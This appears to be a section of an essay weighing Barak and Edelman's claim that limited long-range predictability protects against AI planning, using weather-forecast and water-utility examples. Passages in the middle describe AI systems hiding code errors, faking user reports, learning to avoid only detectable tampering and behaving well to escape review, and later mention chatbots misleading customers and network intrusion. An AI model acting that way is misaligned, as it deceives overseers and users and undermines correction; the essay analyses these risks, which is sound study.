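Even if prediction becomes hopeless beyond some horizon, one forecaster could still be much better than another before that point. One commenter suggested that the difference between two forecasters of unequal ability is largest at intermediate horizons, because both do well on easy near-term questions and neither can predict much about the distant future.

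The earlier weather example shows this. Errors start at 0.25°C and double every two days, and a day's temperature typically differs by 4°C from the usual temperature for that date. Suppose a second forecaster has measurements four times as accurate, and both forecasters switch to predicting the usual temperature once their own forecasts are no better than that. The table shows their skill compared with always predicting the usual temperature.

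| Days ahead | Skill with ordinary measurements | Skill with measurements four times as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 94% | 100% |
| 6 | 75% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 94% |
| 10 | 0% | 75% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

Much better measurements extend the horizon by only four days, so Barak and Edelman are right that the return is small in one sense. But the forecaster with better measurements knows a good deal about those four days, while the other knows nothing. An evaluator of AI plans should worry most about effects in that period. The difference would disappear if the evaluator had the same instruments, as Barak and Edelman assume people would.

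Another critic argued that the essay misapplies chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within bounds, small measurement errors grow until the forecaster can predict only the long-run average, as with the weather. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters yet, and they have long grown without settling at an average. The critic concluded that long-term planning could still be worthwhile.

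Defenders of the paper replied that long-run growth is predictable, and that a simple rule captures it about as well as a complicated one. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so the part a simple rule captures should dominate in the long run. The economic record mostly supports this. Yearly growth is close to unpredictable beyond a few quarters, while a trend line gives a reasonable forecast of income in 25 years.

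But planners can do more than forecast the trend. If two firms start with equal resources, and one's grow by 5% a year and the other's by 3%, the first will have about 1.6 times as much as the second after 25 years. It can do this without forecasting any particular year. This is also why Hubinger worries about systems that learn to gather money and influence, which are useful in almost any future.

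### Planning without a long forecast

A plan can also succeed over many years if somebody keeps adjusting it. Suppose random events push the town's water use away from its target by about 10 units a year. If the managers never change the plan, the typical error after eight years is 10 × √8, or about 28 units. If they read the meters every year and correct the whole deviation, the typical error is only the last year's 10 units. They need to know how a change in the charge will affect water use over the next year, but they don't have to predict droughts in year six.

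An AI system in charge of the reform could also correct course as it went. Its inability to forecast eight years ahead would then do little to protect people from a goal it pursues for eight years. A system that only writes the plan and hands it over can't respond to what happens next. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI assistants can correct course too, including when they dislike where an AI system is heading. That is a good answer as long as people are still reading the meters and can still change the plan.

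People easily mistake the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete for a measure of foresight. METR's figure of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not how far ahead the model can predict. FutureSearch's system worked for five minutes on a forecast reaching to 2040. A programming agent could work for a month without predicting anything beyond its next test, because it can use each test result to decide what to fix. Longer task lengths show that agents can keep correcting themselves for longer, which a system needs to do to run a reform rather than describe one, but they don't show that AI systems can forecast further ahead.

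#### How a short horizon in training can grow

Barak and Edelman expect most useful systems to have only short-term goals. One commenter described how ordinary corrections to training could give a system longer-term ones. In the commenter's example, a company trains an AI system to write code and rewards it for the results in the first hour after release. Some versions learn to hide errors or fake user reports. The company discovers this weeks later, labels those cases as bad, and trains on them. This may teach the system not to tamper with the reports, but it may also teach it to avoid tampering that the company would discover weeks later, which would give it a reason to care about a longer period than anyone intended.

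Selection alone could make long-term goals more common. Suppose 95 of 100 systems have short-term goals and take any chance to cheat, while 5 have long-term goals and behave well to avoid discovery. If each review catches and removes a tenth of the remaining cheats, about 12 are left after 20 reviews, and the share of systems with long-term goals has risen from 5% to about 30%.

A reply in the same discussion objected that companies would have to ignore the danger, although hidden failures would hurt their profits. Others answered that training away the visible problem is easy and looks like a solution. The commenter made a "wild guess" of a 40% chance of a significant tampering problem with current methods. Nobody has measured how often training produces systems with long-term goals, but the argument does show that short-term feedback in each round doesn't ensure short-term goals once people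 start correcting the system with later evidence.

Rewarding a system according to human forecasts can also lengthen its planning horizon. *Non-myopia stories* retells an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo about a system that adds features to a company's software. A person scores each feature by guessing how many users it will bring in. To score well, the system may learn to estimate future users itself and choose features accordingly. It would then be aiming at growth that comes long after each round of training ends. A commenter there doubts that training would produce such deliberate planning, and instead expects a collection of habits that earned high scores in the past.

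In either case the training signal contains only what the scorer believes about the future, so it gives the system no practice at forecasting beyond the scorer's horizon. Any better foresight would have to come from elsewhere, such as the text the system learned from earlier. When that foresight contradicts the scorer's guess, the system earns more reward for matching the guess.

### How much protection unpredictability gives

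Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against the fear of a single, intricate strategy that unfolds over decades exactly as its author foresaw. Nothing in the political and economic records suggests that anyone can forecast that precisely, and AI systems have so far matched the best human forecasters only at short range. AI systems could still surpass people at long range, particularly on slow-moving subjects such as nuclear programmes, where knowledge improved people's forecasts even 25 years ahead.

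The argument gives much less protection against a system that acts step by step. One commenter remarked that a highly capable system would avoid long plans where it had no advantage and choose short ones where it did, such as breaking into computer networks. The shopping chatbots misled their customers in a single conversation. That experiment was small, but it makes Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI manipulating people look too confident.

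The utility's choice of who runs the reform therefore matters more than a guess about how far ahead the AI system can forecast. If the system only writes the plan, its influence over year eight is limited to what it could foresee on the first day, which is probably not much. If it also sets each year's charge, its influence depends on how often the managers review the results and whether they can overrule it.
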